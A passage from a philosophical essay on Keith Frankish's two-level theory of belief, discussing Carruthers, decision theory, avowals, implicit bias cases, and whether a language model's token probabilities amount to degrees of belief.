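Carruthers accepts much of the mechanism but rejects Frankish's description of it. In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, he holds that sensory images, including inner speech, can explain how people reason, with no need for conscious attitudes such as beliefs and decisions. On his account, people reason correctly when they have learned a valid method and remember to use it, though some of what they learn is only a rule of thumb, such as sleeping on a problem.

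Carruthers's argument against conscious attitudes depends on what a decision is. If Ana decides to put the crackers back, she should not need to settle the matter again before she acts. But silently saying "I'll put them back" does not settle it by itself. She must also understand the sentence, take it as a commitment and want to keep that commitment, all of which happens non-consciously. He concludes that the real decision is non-conscious and that the sentence is only one of its causes. Similar reasoning applies to judgements, so on his view System 2, the slow and conscious kind of thinking, has no attitudes of its own.

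Frankish replies that System 2 attitudes are virtual and partly realised in System 1 attitudes. On this view, Ana's decision includes both the silent sentence and the non-conscious belief and desire that give it its effect. One could compare this to signing a lease. A signature makes someone pay rent only if people understand the document and are willing to abide by it, but people really do bind themselves by signing.

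Carruthers could answer that a lease is a social arrangement spread over time, whereas a decision should be a single mental event. This is not obvious, since even on his view some processing must occur between Ana's decision and the movement of her hand, and a strong enough desire could still interfere. The dispute is largely about which part of an agreed sequence should be called the "decision". If Carruthers is right, graded states can still produce everything that Frankish describes, but the result will not count as conscious categorical belief.

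The choice of name does affect what people can know about their own minds. Carruthers thinks people learn about their thoughts by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. He rejects the mixed view that people interpret their unconscious thoughts but have introspective access to their conscious ones. Frankish (2009), in *How we know our conscious minds*, defends the mixed view and says it requires no introspective mechanisms beyond those Carruthers accepts. If a conscious thought consists partly of an inner sentence, Ana can be directly aware of the sentence, but she may have to find out from her behaviour whether she is also committed to acting on it.

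Frankish's reply depends on describing the same mind at two levels, and Robert Rupert is suspicious of such descriptions. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he says he has found no case where cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model of their data because a worse one fit prior claims about persons. If he is right, everyday talk about belief cannot justify virtual attitudes, and they have to appear in the best models of how people behave.

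Frankish can accept this standard. If a model of Sully's bets predicts new bets much better when it includes a fixed value for keeping his commitment, psychologists have a scientific reason to include the commitment.

### What decision theory can explain without two levels

Frankish introduced two levels partly to answer the Bayesian challenge, the argument that credences and desires leave no role for plain belief. Sargent (2009), in *Answering the Bayesian Challenge*, thinks that ordinary decision theory can answer it. Calculating expected value takes time and effort, while acting on an existing belief requires very little of either. Acting on the belief can therefore be the rational option even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice.

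Ana's packing shows how this could work. At her credence of 0.63 in rain, packing the umbrella has an expected value of about 1.16 and packing the boots about −0.84. If she acts on "it will rain", she packs both, for a total of 0.32. If she calculates, she packs only the umbrella, for 1.16. But if the effort of calculating takes away 1 unit, she is left with 0.16, so she would have done better to act on her plain belief, even though it leads her to pack the boots.

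Sargent considers the objection that other shortcuts might be better. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He replies that maximin also takes some effort, and that he claims only that acting on a belief is sometimes rational. He leaves out the effort of forming the belief, because the person has already formed it when she comes to decide. He also distinguishes levels of decision, and holds that acting as if a belief is true can be rational at a higher level. For example, a person choosing between ways of making up her mind might rationally choose to rely on what she believes.

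This argument removes one reason for accepting Frankish's theory. If plain belief is useful because it saves effort, its usefulness is no evidence that people have two levels of mind. The argument also counts against the claim that realisation is the only way to have beliefs that matter to action. It does not rule out realisation, because Sargent assumes that the person has a belief without trying to show what it consists of.

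A defender can also ask what determines whether Ana relies on a belief or calculates. If she had to calculate to decide this, she would use up the effort she hoped to save. Something must lead her to rely on her belief about the rain, and to stop relying on her belief about the mushroom, without a further calculation. Non-conscious graded states could do this, but so could a habit.

Sargent's argument works best if calculating is hard, as it is when Ana does arithmetic in her head. If her basic mind weighs outcomes quickly and without effort, as Frankish's first premise suggests, there may be little time or effort to save. On the sampling theory, the difficulty falls between these cases, since every extra sample the brain draws takes time.

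### One system or two

Frankish could have accepted both kinds of belief and given each its own machinery. The reviewer who wanted a single kind of belief also points out that Frankish never discusses this option in the 2004 book or explains why one mind must be realised in the other. Toribio suggests that he wanted to protect the everyday assumption that beliefs come and go one at a time. If the supermind had its own part of the brain, that assumption would become a prediction about how that part stores information, and neuroscientists might prove it false. This risk gives Frankish a reason to want realisation to be true, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

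Some psychologists expect to find separate machinery. *Spot the difference* (2012) holds that intuitive and reflective thinking differ in what they compute, but predicts that the debate will be decided at the implementational level, by whether the two have distinct cognitive and neural systems. According to Frankish's handout, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich are more cautious. They have dropped the word "system" and speak of two types of processing, each of which several systems may support. Evans distinguishes the slower type by its use of working memory, and Stanovich by the ability to think about a situation without treating it as real. They still expect the two types to be separate in the brain to some degree.

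Other researchers doubt that the division is so sharp. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, place both kinds of thinking within the Common Model, a general outline of the computational units in a mind. They find that the features supposedly distinctive of each kind lie on a spectrum. Mugg (2015) rejects the division into two types of process and proposes a different architecture for human reasoning. Neither position would refute Frankish, because a single set of mechanisms could have the two levels of organisation that realisation requires. A commitment can also be all-or-nothing even if the reasoning that uses it varies in how slow, conscious and effortful it is.

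Theories with two separate systems have trouble explaining how the mind switches from one to the other. Suppose only deliberation can produce the right answer to a problem. Before deliberating, the person needs some sign that her quick answer is not good enough, but her fast system cannot produce the better one for comparison. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys argues that popular accounts of the switch fail because they assume that only deliberation can produce certain responses.

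In Frankish's theory, fast processes don't have to hand problems over to a separate slow system, because they carry out all slow reasoning themselves. They choose each step, solve the small problem involved and decide whether to continue. Someone doing long division on paper, for example, breaks a hard problem into easy ones, such as how many sevens there are in 45, and answers each from memory. Avoiding the handover is an advantage, but a theory with separate systems could match it if the fast system monitored its own uncertainty and started the slow one when that uncertainty was too high.

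### Findings that would tell them apart

Many familiar results fit both theories. For example, if people reason worse while repeating a word aloud, this may show only that reasoning uses inner speech, which a separate system could also use. More useful tests would look for ways that conscious belief depends on non-conscious belief.

Brain damage could provide a test. Both theories allow a patient to lose conscious reasoning but keep the graded expectations that guide her when she packs a bag or crosses a road. They disagree about whether a patient could lose all her graded, non-conscious beliefs and desires and still reason from her premises and act on her conclusions. This would be possible if conscious beliefs have separate machinery, but not if Frankish is right, because she would have no graded beliefs or desires left to keep her to her commitments. Finding such a patient would be strong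 evidence against realisation in humans, though the case would be inconclusive if the damage had spared her beliefs about her own commitments.

An experimenter could also try to change people's confidence that they have made a commitment without changing their confidence in the claim itself. Suppose people read about a food additive and tick a box to show whether they have made up their minds to avoid it. A week later, the experimenter shows some of them an altered form on which they seem to have ticked "undecided". On Frankish's account, their earlier conclusion should then have much less influence on what they choose to eat, even if they think the additive is just as harmful as before. If they instead have a separately stored belief about the additive, it should go on affecting their choices. The experimenter would have to measure both kinds of confidence, because people who doubt that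 they made up their minds may also come to doubt the evidence.

Cases where conscious and non-conscious beliefs conflict are probably the most promising test. Jo, who sincerely says that black and white people are equally trustworthy but non-consciously believes otherwise, has to choose between two builders. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, Frankish calls it a "relatively comforting picture" that her biased belief guides unreflective behaviour while her unbiased one guides the actions she consciously plans. On that picture, a careful decision should be free of bias. But if the conscious belief is realised in graded states, the biased belief still competes with it even while she deliberates.

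Suppose that Jo's non-conscious credence in a builder's trustworthiness is 0.1 higher for Peter, who is white, than for Paul, who is black. Her commitment to treating them as equals leads her to toss a coin, and keeping it is worth 4.85 units to her. By the standards of her basic mind, tossing the coin costs half of 0.1 times the value of having a trustworthy builder:

- For a small job, where a trustworthy builder is worth 20 units, the cost is 1. She tosses the coin.
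- For a large job, where a trustworthy builder is worth 200 units, the cost is 10. She hires Peter.

She should switch at about 97 units, however long she thinks about it. If a separate conscious system controlled her choice, the size of the job should make no difference, since she consciously regards the two men as equally trustworthy. A defender of separate systems could say that a large job makes her anxious, so intuition controls her choice again. To test this, an experimenter could give people plenty of time and check whether signs of anxiety predict who switches.

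Precise tests of this sort need precise theories, which are still rare. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) describe existing accounts of the two systems as largely verbal and underspecified. In their view, earlier computational models were narrow, lacked a rigorous fit to data, and did not adequately capture how and when deliberation starts. They have developed six models of their own. Psychologists cannot say whether human minds work as Frankish describes until such models include a person's beliefs about her commitments and how much she values keeping them.

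## What people report when they say what they believe

When Ana says "It will rain", she doesn't state a probability. Frankish's second premise generalises from remarks like hers to the claim that conscious belief, the kind people express in language, is categorical. An obvious objection is that people consciously feel more sure of some things than of others. Walking to the station, Ana may feel fairly sure she locked the door and completely sure she turned off the oven. She seems to be aware of the difference without having to infer it from which one she goes back to check.

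### Feeling more and less sure

Psychologists use such feelings to find out which of a person's mental states are conscious. Dienes examines two tests in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*. Under the guessing criterion, someone has unconscious knowledge if she does better than chance on answers she calls guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, she has it if she is no more accurate when she is confident than when she is not.

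Suppose Ana looks at 200 photographs of evening skies, half of which were followed by rain, and says for each whether it rained. She calls 100 of her answers guesses but gets 65 of them right, so she knows something about skies without being aware of it. She is sure of the other 100 and gets 90 right, so her conscious confidence also reflects how good her evidence is. Dienes argues that biases can distort such tests. For example, a cautious person may say "guess" when she has an inkling.

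People's confidence ratings are imperfect but informative. Those given by Maniscalco and Lau's participants retained most of the available information. So some graded information seems to reach consciousness, or at least what people can report.

Frankish can accept this if the feeling of being sure is not itself the belief. In *Belief about Probability* (2024), Buchanan and Dogramaci observe that people can sense exactly how painful a pain is, even if they struggle to describe it, but usually find it extremely hard to tell exactly how high a credence is. If Ana's credence of 0.63 were a conscious feeling, she would probably notice when it rose to 0.7. Mark Kaplan went further in 1989, claiming that if we trust introspection, real investigators do not have the degrees of confidence that Bayesians ascribe to them. Neither claim counts against non-conscious graded belief.

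### Beliefs about probability

Ana can also say "It will probably rain", and then her words do express a degree. Frankish can reply that she has a categorical belief about a probability. A belief that rain has a probability of 0.63 need not be a 63 per cent belief, just as a belief that the water tank is 63 per cent full is not a 63 per cent belief. In 2020, Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson set out the view that all credences are beliefs about probabilities. Buchanan and Dogramaci defend a new version, in which a credence is a belief about evidential probability, or how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim.

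One of their arguments starts from assertion. Someone who says that rain is very likely asserts this to no greater degree than someone who says that rain is unlikely, so the probability must be part of what they assert. A listener who trusts the speaker can reply that he believes what she said. If people believe the same things that they assert, the probability must also be part of what they believe.

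The view would also explain why people can know that they are confident without knowing how confident. If a novelist says only that a detective is tall, readers can't discover his exact height because he doesn't have one. Similarly, Ana may believe that the chance of rain is high without believing that it is 0.63 or any other exact figure. If so, she has no exact figure to report.

Critics object that the view makes some disagreements impossible. If Ana has seen a dark sky and her friend has seen a forecast of clear weather, "rain is likely" might be true on her evidence and false on his. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer with John MacFarlane's idea that the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them. On this account, Ana should judge her friend's claim that "rain is unlikely" by the evidence she has now, rather than treat it as a remark about his evidence. On her evidence the claim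 is false, so they do disagree.

Another objection is that people can be more or less confident without having a concept of evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that a child who believes it is noon needs no concept of time zones, although time zones help determine whether she is right. They accept that anyone with a credence needs some concept of probability, and they think this requirement is about as demanding as it should be.

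In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz rejects the view that they are. Bayesians use "credence" for the confidence that shows up in a person's bets and other choices. We can imagine someone who bets on a claim and calls herself confident of it, but judges that it has a low probability on all the relevant evidence. She may be irrational, but this description of her would make no sense if her credence were simply a belief about evidential probability.

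Schwarz suggests repairing the definition by dropping evidence from it and letting "rain has a probability of 0.63" be true or false relative to an assignment of probabilities. But believing such a claim is then no longer a way of representing the world, and we may need the notion of credence to explain what the belief is. He adds that decision theory explains choices by credences and desires. If credences were beliefs about probability, no other beliefs would help explain choices, which is the Bayesian challenge again.

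Schwarz's criticism barely weakens Frankish's reply, because Frankish needs only a small part of Buchanan and Dogramaci's view. He can still hold that credences are graded and non-conscious, and claim that the conscious thought "it will probably rain" is a premise like any other. He should not accept the whole view, because on that view the graded, non-conscious beliefs of his first premise would be categorical.

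The reply works for doubts that people put into words. But when Ana just feels uneasy about the door, she has not accepted any premise about probability. So we should read the second premise more narrowly, as the claim that the beliefs people explicitly reason from are categorical. Feelings of confidence can be both conscious and graded, and they may influence which premises a person adopts and how much she relies on them.

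### Why perception does not seem probabilistic

Vision raises a similar puzzle. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?*, asks why normal conscious perception does not reflect the full range of probabilities that Bayesian accounts attribute to it. Each motion-sensitive neuron in a visual area called MT responds to a broad range of directions. But someone watching a flock of birds sees them heading one way, not a spread of directions with a probability for each.

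Steven Gross, commenting on Nick Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks that defenders of the view that perception is probabilistic can answer Block, whether the probabilities belong to what perceptual states represent or to the attitudes that go with those states. The same choice divides Buchanan and Dogramaci from other Bayesians. A simple answer would be that the visual system weighs many directions but passes on only its best estimate. The weighing would then happen in a part of the person and never reach her consciousness, much as people who saw and felt a ridge presumably experienced a single height.

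The dispute is partly about definitions, which Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify by debating the question together in *Is perception probabilistic?* If the simple answer is right, vision resembles Frankish's picture, because graded non-conscious processing leads to a definite conscious result. The resemblance is not close, since people do not commit themselves to seeing the birds fly north.

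### Three accounts of an avowal

Even if the beliefs people reason from are categorical, that does not settle what Ana is doing when she says "I believe that it will rain". Philosophers call a sincere first-person statement like this an avowal.

On the descriptive account, Ana looks inward, finds a belief and reports it, as she might report an itch. Her report is true if she has the belief and false if she doesn't. She can overlook a belief or mistake a hope for one. She has the authority of a good witness because she is better placed to look than anyone else, but a friend who has watched her for years might still know better. If Carruthers is right that people learn about their thoughts by interpreting themselves, she has even less authority.

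Such mistakes need not be irrational. Some philosophers argue that people who did not know their own beliefs would be vulnerable to a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush, 2016) argues that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not have this result.

On the expressive account, Ana expresses her belief when she says "I believe that it will rain", just as she expresses her pain when she says "Ouch!", and she describes her mind in neither case. Buchanan and Dogramaci draw a similar distinction for confidence: "There's a high chance of rain" expresses a high credence, while "I'm confident that it will rain" attributes one to the speaker. Ana may be insincere, or wrong about the rain, but she cannot be mistaken about her own mind if she has made no claim about it. The account also offers a simple explanation of her authority about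 what she believes, which is that nobody else can express her beliefs for her.

But an avowal is like a description in other ways. Ana's friend can answer "No, you don't, you've left your boots by the door." And if he tells someone else "Ana believes that it will rain", he seems to be making the same claim she did. The expressive account therefore suits the bare "It will rain" better than it suits a sentence that mentions belief.

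Frankish argues that avowing a belief makes or renews a commitment. In his example, when Jo tells herself that black people are no less trustworthy than white people, she commits herself to upholding that view and acting in line with it. She speaks with the authority of someone entitled to decide, so she cannot easily be wrong about making the commitment, just as someone who says "I promise" cannot easily be wrong about promising. But she can fail to keep the commitment, and she may be wrong if she adds that she has held the view for years.

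Richard Moran likewise explains the authority of avowals as the authority to make up one's own mind. Webber (2015), in *Habituation and First-Person Authority*, objects that Moran's theory leaves no room for habituation as a normal part of how minds work. Webber thinks at least one form of implicit bias may be a habituated belief, and nobody can remove a habit just by deciding to.

The objection is less serious for Frankish, who gives people authority over their commitments but not over their basic beliefs. He allows that Jo may be wrong when she says she believes black people are trustworthy, because she may attend to what she says and neglect what she does. She is not lying, and she would be sincerely offended if challenged. Frankish wrote this while doubting that commitments are beliefs. If they are, Jo has the superbelief she reports but lacks the matching basic belief.

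On the descriptive account, people discover a belief when they avow it, while on Frankish's account they decide on it. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, doubt that the difference is always sharp. They imagine Sally, who is certain that cows can suffer but cannot accept that a cow's life matters in the way a person's does, and who buys milk for her children. If she asks herself what she really believes about farm animals, she may conclude that their moral status gives her no reason to change her habits. Or she may conclude from the same facts about herself that she has strong views about their suffering, and become a vegan. There may be no fact about whether she discovered her belief or created it.

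Crane and Farkas compare a conscious judgement to a scientific model, which simplifies a messy reality to make sense of it. This simplification would explain why people state their beliefs categorically even if the states behind those statements are not categorical. But Crane and Farkas also hold that the unconscious mind need not divide into beliefs and desires. Frankish cannot easily accept this, since he builds superbeliefs out of basic beliefs and basic desires.

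### The glass bridge and the biased egalitarian

The accounts are easiest to tell apart when a person's words and actions conflict. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne describes a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. She knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says it will hold her weight, but she trembles and sweats on the bridge and is eager to get across. In a more extreme version, she says the same thing but will not step onto the bridge.

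Refusing to step on it would not prove that she thinks the bridge unsafe. Suppose that her credence that it will hold is 0.99999, that crossing is worth 1 unit to her, and that a fall would cost her 1,000,000. The expected value of crossing is then:

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9

She should stay off the bridge, although she is almost certain that it is safe. But if she readily takes greater risks for equally small rewards, perhaps on the drive to the canyon, her credence does not explain why she refuses to cross, and fear probably does.

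Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she does for a white applicant. She may know all this about herself and try to change.

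### Four verdicts

Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people in such cases believe what they say. Gendler's reason is that beliefs respond at once to evidence. If the staff announced a crack in the glass, the visitor would stop saying that the bridge was safe, but their reassurances do not stop her trembling. Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic pattern of response that changes with habit and not with evidence. Stephen Stich connected belief with speech for a different reason, arguing that beliefs combine freely in inference.

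Marley-Payne argues that speech does not deserve this priority. What people say can respond slowly or selectively to evidence. He imagines a teenager who changes his mind about how to get a good job when his friends tell him that the market has changed, but not when his family tell him the same thing. In a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than those who did not. The things people can say also do not always combine freely. Someone may fail to think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", even though she can spell "deny" immediately when asked.

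Mental states that people do not put into words can meet both standards fairly well. Shook and Fazio found in 2008 that white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer won a point with a series of shots that exploited Rafael Nadal's position and allowed for his speed. Federer played them too quickly to have planned them consciously.

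The opposite extreme is to say that people believe what their conduct shows. David Hunter takes this view of some cases, including Juliet's. He holds that Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, much as a smoker can be alienated from her desire for a cigarette. Marley-Payne's view is less extreme, since he counts both of Juliet's states as beliefs.

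Schwitzgebel feels the appeal of Hunter's verdict, because Juliet's students and colleagues mainly need to know how she will treat them. But arguing for equality is also an action, and when she rejects the racist view, she is in one important respect not acting as if it were true. Some beliefs make no difference to conduct apart from speech. A commenter on Marley-Payne's paper gave the example of occasionalism, the doctrine that God directly causes every event. Two people who disagreed about it might behave identically except when they discussed it.

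Schwitzgebel himself concludes that Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. He takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel, and she has only some of the dispositions that belong to a belief in equality. He compares her to a computer that is unstable only after a print job, which we can't simply call stable or unstable. A short answer may be enough for some purposes. We can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and that she doesn't if a black student is wondering whether to take her class. A careful answer has to describe her dispositions in more detail.

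Being in between differs from having a credence of 0.5, because someone with that credence would hesitate in the debate, and Juliet does not. She is close to one extreme when she argues and closer to the other when she grades, and a single number cannot represent both. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that a person's confidence shifts with the context. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither equality nor her students.

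In a reply to Marley-Payne, Frankish proposes that Juliet has two beliefs of different kinds. Her egalitarian belief guides her by coming to mind as a conscious thought, while her biased belief guides her by default. Both can affect what she says and what she does. The egalitarian belief may lead her to campaign for fair grading, and the biased one may lead her to remark that some student isn't very bright. The difference affects how her behavior might be changed, because rational argument is more likely to alter a conscious belief than a non-conscious one, and Juliet will usually do better if she reflects before acting.

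Marley-Payne answers that two kinds of belief are too few. A person's snap assertions can conflict with her considered ones, and her mental image of a city can contain details she cannot put into words. He would say that people believe things relative to particular tasks. Frankish allows for further distinctions within each kind, but he then has to show that the division between conscious and non-conscious belief is the deepest. Juliet's case makes this harder because she reacts against blatant racism without consulting her principles, so her automatic responses are mixed. Frankish could reply that years of acting on her principles have changed some of her basic beliefs and not others.

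Schwitzgebel thinks that saying someone believes both a claim and its negation only confuses matters, unless one adds in what respects she acts on each. Frankish does add this, so the two can agree about most of what Juliet will do. Frankish's verdict is more informative if conscious thought does make the difference, but otherwise Schwitzgebel's is safer.

The conflict may sometimes be between a belief and another kind of mental state. Crane and Farkas point out that fear could explain the visitor's trembling on the glass bridge, and that a preference for the company of white people could explain some discrimination. In *Biased by our Imaginings*, Sullivan-Bissett proposes that implicit biases consist of unconscious imaginings. Fear is a very plausible explanation of the trembling, since people often fear things they know to be harmless. Preference is a less plausible explanation of Juliet's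 case, because an insightful comment from a black student surprises her, and surprise is a sign of what she expected rather than whose company she likes.

### What the visitor and Juliet express

Suppose Juliet sees figures showing that she gives black students lower marks for equally good work. If "I believe that all races are equally intelligent" only reported what she found by looking inward, the figures would be evidence against it, and she could withdraw it without shame, as she would a wrong guess about her pulse. She is more likely to stand by what she said and be ashamed of her marking. Frankish's account of such beliefs as commitments explains this well, because people who break a commitment often reproach themselves without giving it up. But she might also be ashamed because she wants others to think her fair, so her reaction isn't decisive.

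A colleague could still reasonably tell her, "You don't really believe that." He may accept that she has committed herself to equality but dispute what her avowal suggests about her general outlook, and her marking is relevant to that. An avowal can therefore commit the speaker and also give others reason to expect the conduct that normally goes with it.

The visitor who trembles as she crosses has not broken her commitment, because she still reasons from "the bridge is safe" and trembling is not something she does for a reason. If she refuses to step on the bridge, and the stakes do not justify staying off, Frankish would call her refusal weakness of will. In both cases, her statement that the bridge is safe is good evidence of what she will take for granted when she plans her route or advises a friend. It is weaker evidence of her credence, which would show more clearly in how much she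 would pay to insure herself against a fall.

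## Whether the probabilities in a language model are degrees of belief

Frankish explains a person's plain beliefs in terms of graded ones. A language model may seem to have graded beliefs, since it computes a probability for every possible next word before it writes one. Whether these probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief, depends on what they are probabilities of and on how the model uses them.

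### From internal activity to the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model processes an input such as "The capital of Australia is". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the embedding for "is" comes to reflect "capital" and "Australia", and then transforms each embedding separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final embedding alone, so all the information relevant to the prediction has to reach that embedding.

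From that embedding the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the "temperature", which the user can set. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

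In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model on huge amounts of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The probabilities therefore estimate how text continues, which can differ from what is true. After "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a good model should give "Sydney" a high probability even if it has excellent information about Australia. Later training changes the probabilities by rewarding helpful and truthful answers, but they are still probabilities of tokens.

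### From words to propositions

Suppose someone asks a model what the capital of Australia is, and it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "the city of Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.3. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The first two answers both express the proposition that Canberra is the capital, so the probability that the model will express that proposition is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, although no single answer has that probability.

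Even 0.7 is only the probability that the model will answer that Canberra is the capital. To treat it as a credence, one needs a principle that connects the chance of giving an answer with confidence that the answer is true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider three such principles for yes-or-no questions and reject them all:

- The credence is the probability of "Yes". But the model might also agree by answering "sure" or "absolutely".
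- The credence is the total probability of all affirmative answers. But some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for agreeing and disagreeing will not add up to 1.
- The credence is the affirmative total divided by the affirmative and negative totals together. This leaves out "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which are reasonable answers to the question.

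There is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably" into a single degree of belief. Models also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and preferring one wording would be arbitrary.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the last principle:

credence in a claim = assent / (assent + dissent)

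They deliberately leave out answers such as "I am quite sure" and "it is doubtful". They regard these as comments on the speaker's own state, and think one should measure a model's credence before asking whether its comments match that credence. This sensibly separates the two questions, but it can give strange results. If a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.98, "yes" 0.02 and "no" 0, and "probably" counted as a comment, the formula would make the model certain of "yes".

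### One claim, four numbers

Researchers have used four kinds of measurement to find a model's credence. Suppose they apply all four to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and to its negation, and get these invented results:

| Measure | Canberra is the capital | Canberra is not the capital | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Frequency over 100 samples | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
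| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Probe's reading | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The answer probabilities come from Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which divides the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. When asked whether Canberra is the capital, the model gives 0.56 to assent and 0.14 to dissent, so the result is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. When asked whether it is the case that Canberra is not the capital, it gives 0.28 to assent and 0.52 to dissent, so the result is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. To get the frequencies, the researchers ask the model 100 times what the capital is and count the answers. To get its stated confidence, they ask it how sure it is. The probe is a separate classifier trained to tell true sentences from false ones by the model's internal activity.

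Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test probabilities like these by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent with a credence of 0.80 that Canberra is the capital and 0.35 that it is not should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is, and 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. It would pay $1.15 in total for two tickets that are together worth $1.

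The 0.80 may still be a credence even though the two numbers do not add up to 1. People's estimates break the rules of probability too, and Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a standard of rationality, not as part of what a credence is. A sum of 1.00 does not count in favour of the other measures either. The frequencies add up because each answer is counted in one of two categories, and the stated figures may add up only because the model can subtract 95 from 100.

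Keeling and Street also object that random sampling selects the words of a stated confidence, so any single report might have come out differently. Asking many times would show where the reports cluster, as it might with a person, but they argue that the clustering would depend on settings outside the model, which can change while the model stays the same. In the Canberra example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the expected number of "Canberra" answers from 70 to about 76. Some programs draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, only "Canberra" would qualify, so all 100 answers would be "Canberra".

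Keeling and Street think that using the temperature from training, usually 1, and drawing from all the tokens would remove these distortions. They still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reveal a credence. Icard's view that a person's probabilities are propensities to sample suggests a reason, but a person samples events from her model of the world, whereas a language model samples answers. If it answers "Canberra" 70 times out of 100, that may reflect a 0.7 share for Canberra in its model of the world, or only a habit of answering in a certain way.

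So none of the four numbers is by definition the model's credence. If the model has a credence, each number could be evidence of it, as a person's bets, words and hesitations are evidence of theirs.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Keeling and Street defend three claims. First, researchers who make such measurements generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. Second, it is plausible that models have credences, but nobody has shown that they do. Third, even if models have credences, the usual tests may not track them. The objections above support this third claim.

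Researchers might instead be using "credence" as shorthand for a token's probability. Keeling and Street reply that researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about which word comes next. Or they might only want useful numbers, such as confidence figures that match how often a model is right. But many researchers say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could produce good figures just by imitating a well-informed person. This worry makes sense only if they think the model has a real level of confidence that the figures could misrepresent.

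Some researchers use "belief" in a weaker sense. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, defines a model's "beliefs" as the probability estimates it gives when prompted. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions. Under this definition, models certainly have beliefs, but calling the estimates beliefs doesn't help explain why models answer as they do.

The case for real credences is that they would explain what models can do. A model can move around a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout. It may do this using states that correspond to degrees of confidence about where things are, or using patterns in how people write about spaces. Probes can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so that activity carries information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out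 that a state can carry this information without being a belief, as a desire would if its strength happened to correlate with truth. The state could also be a belief that is simply present or absent, rather than one held to a degree.

Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Frankish requires less of basic beliefs, which he treats as dispositions to behave. On his view, a model would have graded beliefs if a single set of credences and values fitted its choices across many situations. Keeling and Street set this reading aside because researchers usually cite reports and frequencies as evidence, not choices. But choices are the most relevant evidence for the comparison with Frankish's theory.

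### What a probe would have to find

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Economists learn a person's credences by offering bets, but a model cannot collect winnings and may have no preference for money. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and they propose four standards for treating it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

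Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help to explain the model's success. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their data contained no negated claims. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had presumably detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. For example, in any set of claims about uncontroversial facts, the true claims are also the ones that are easy to verify online.

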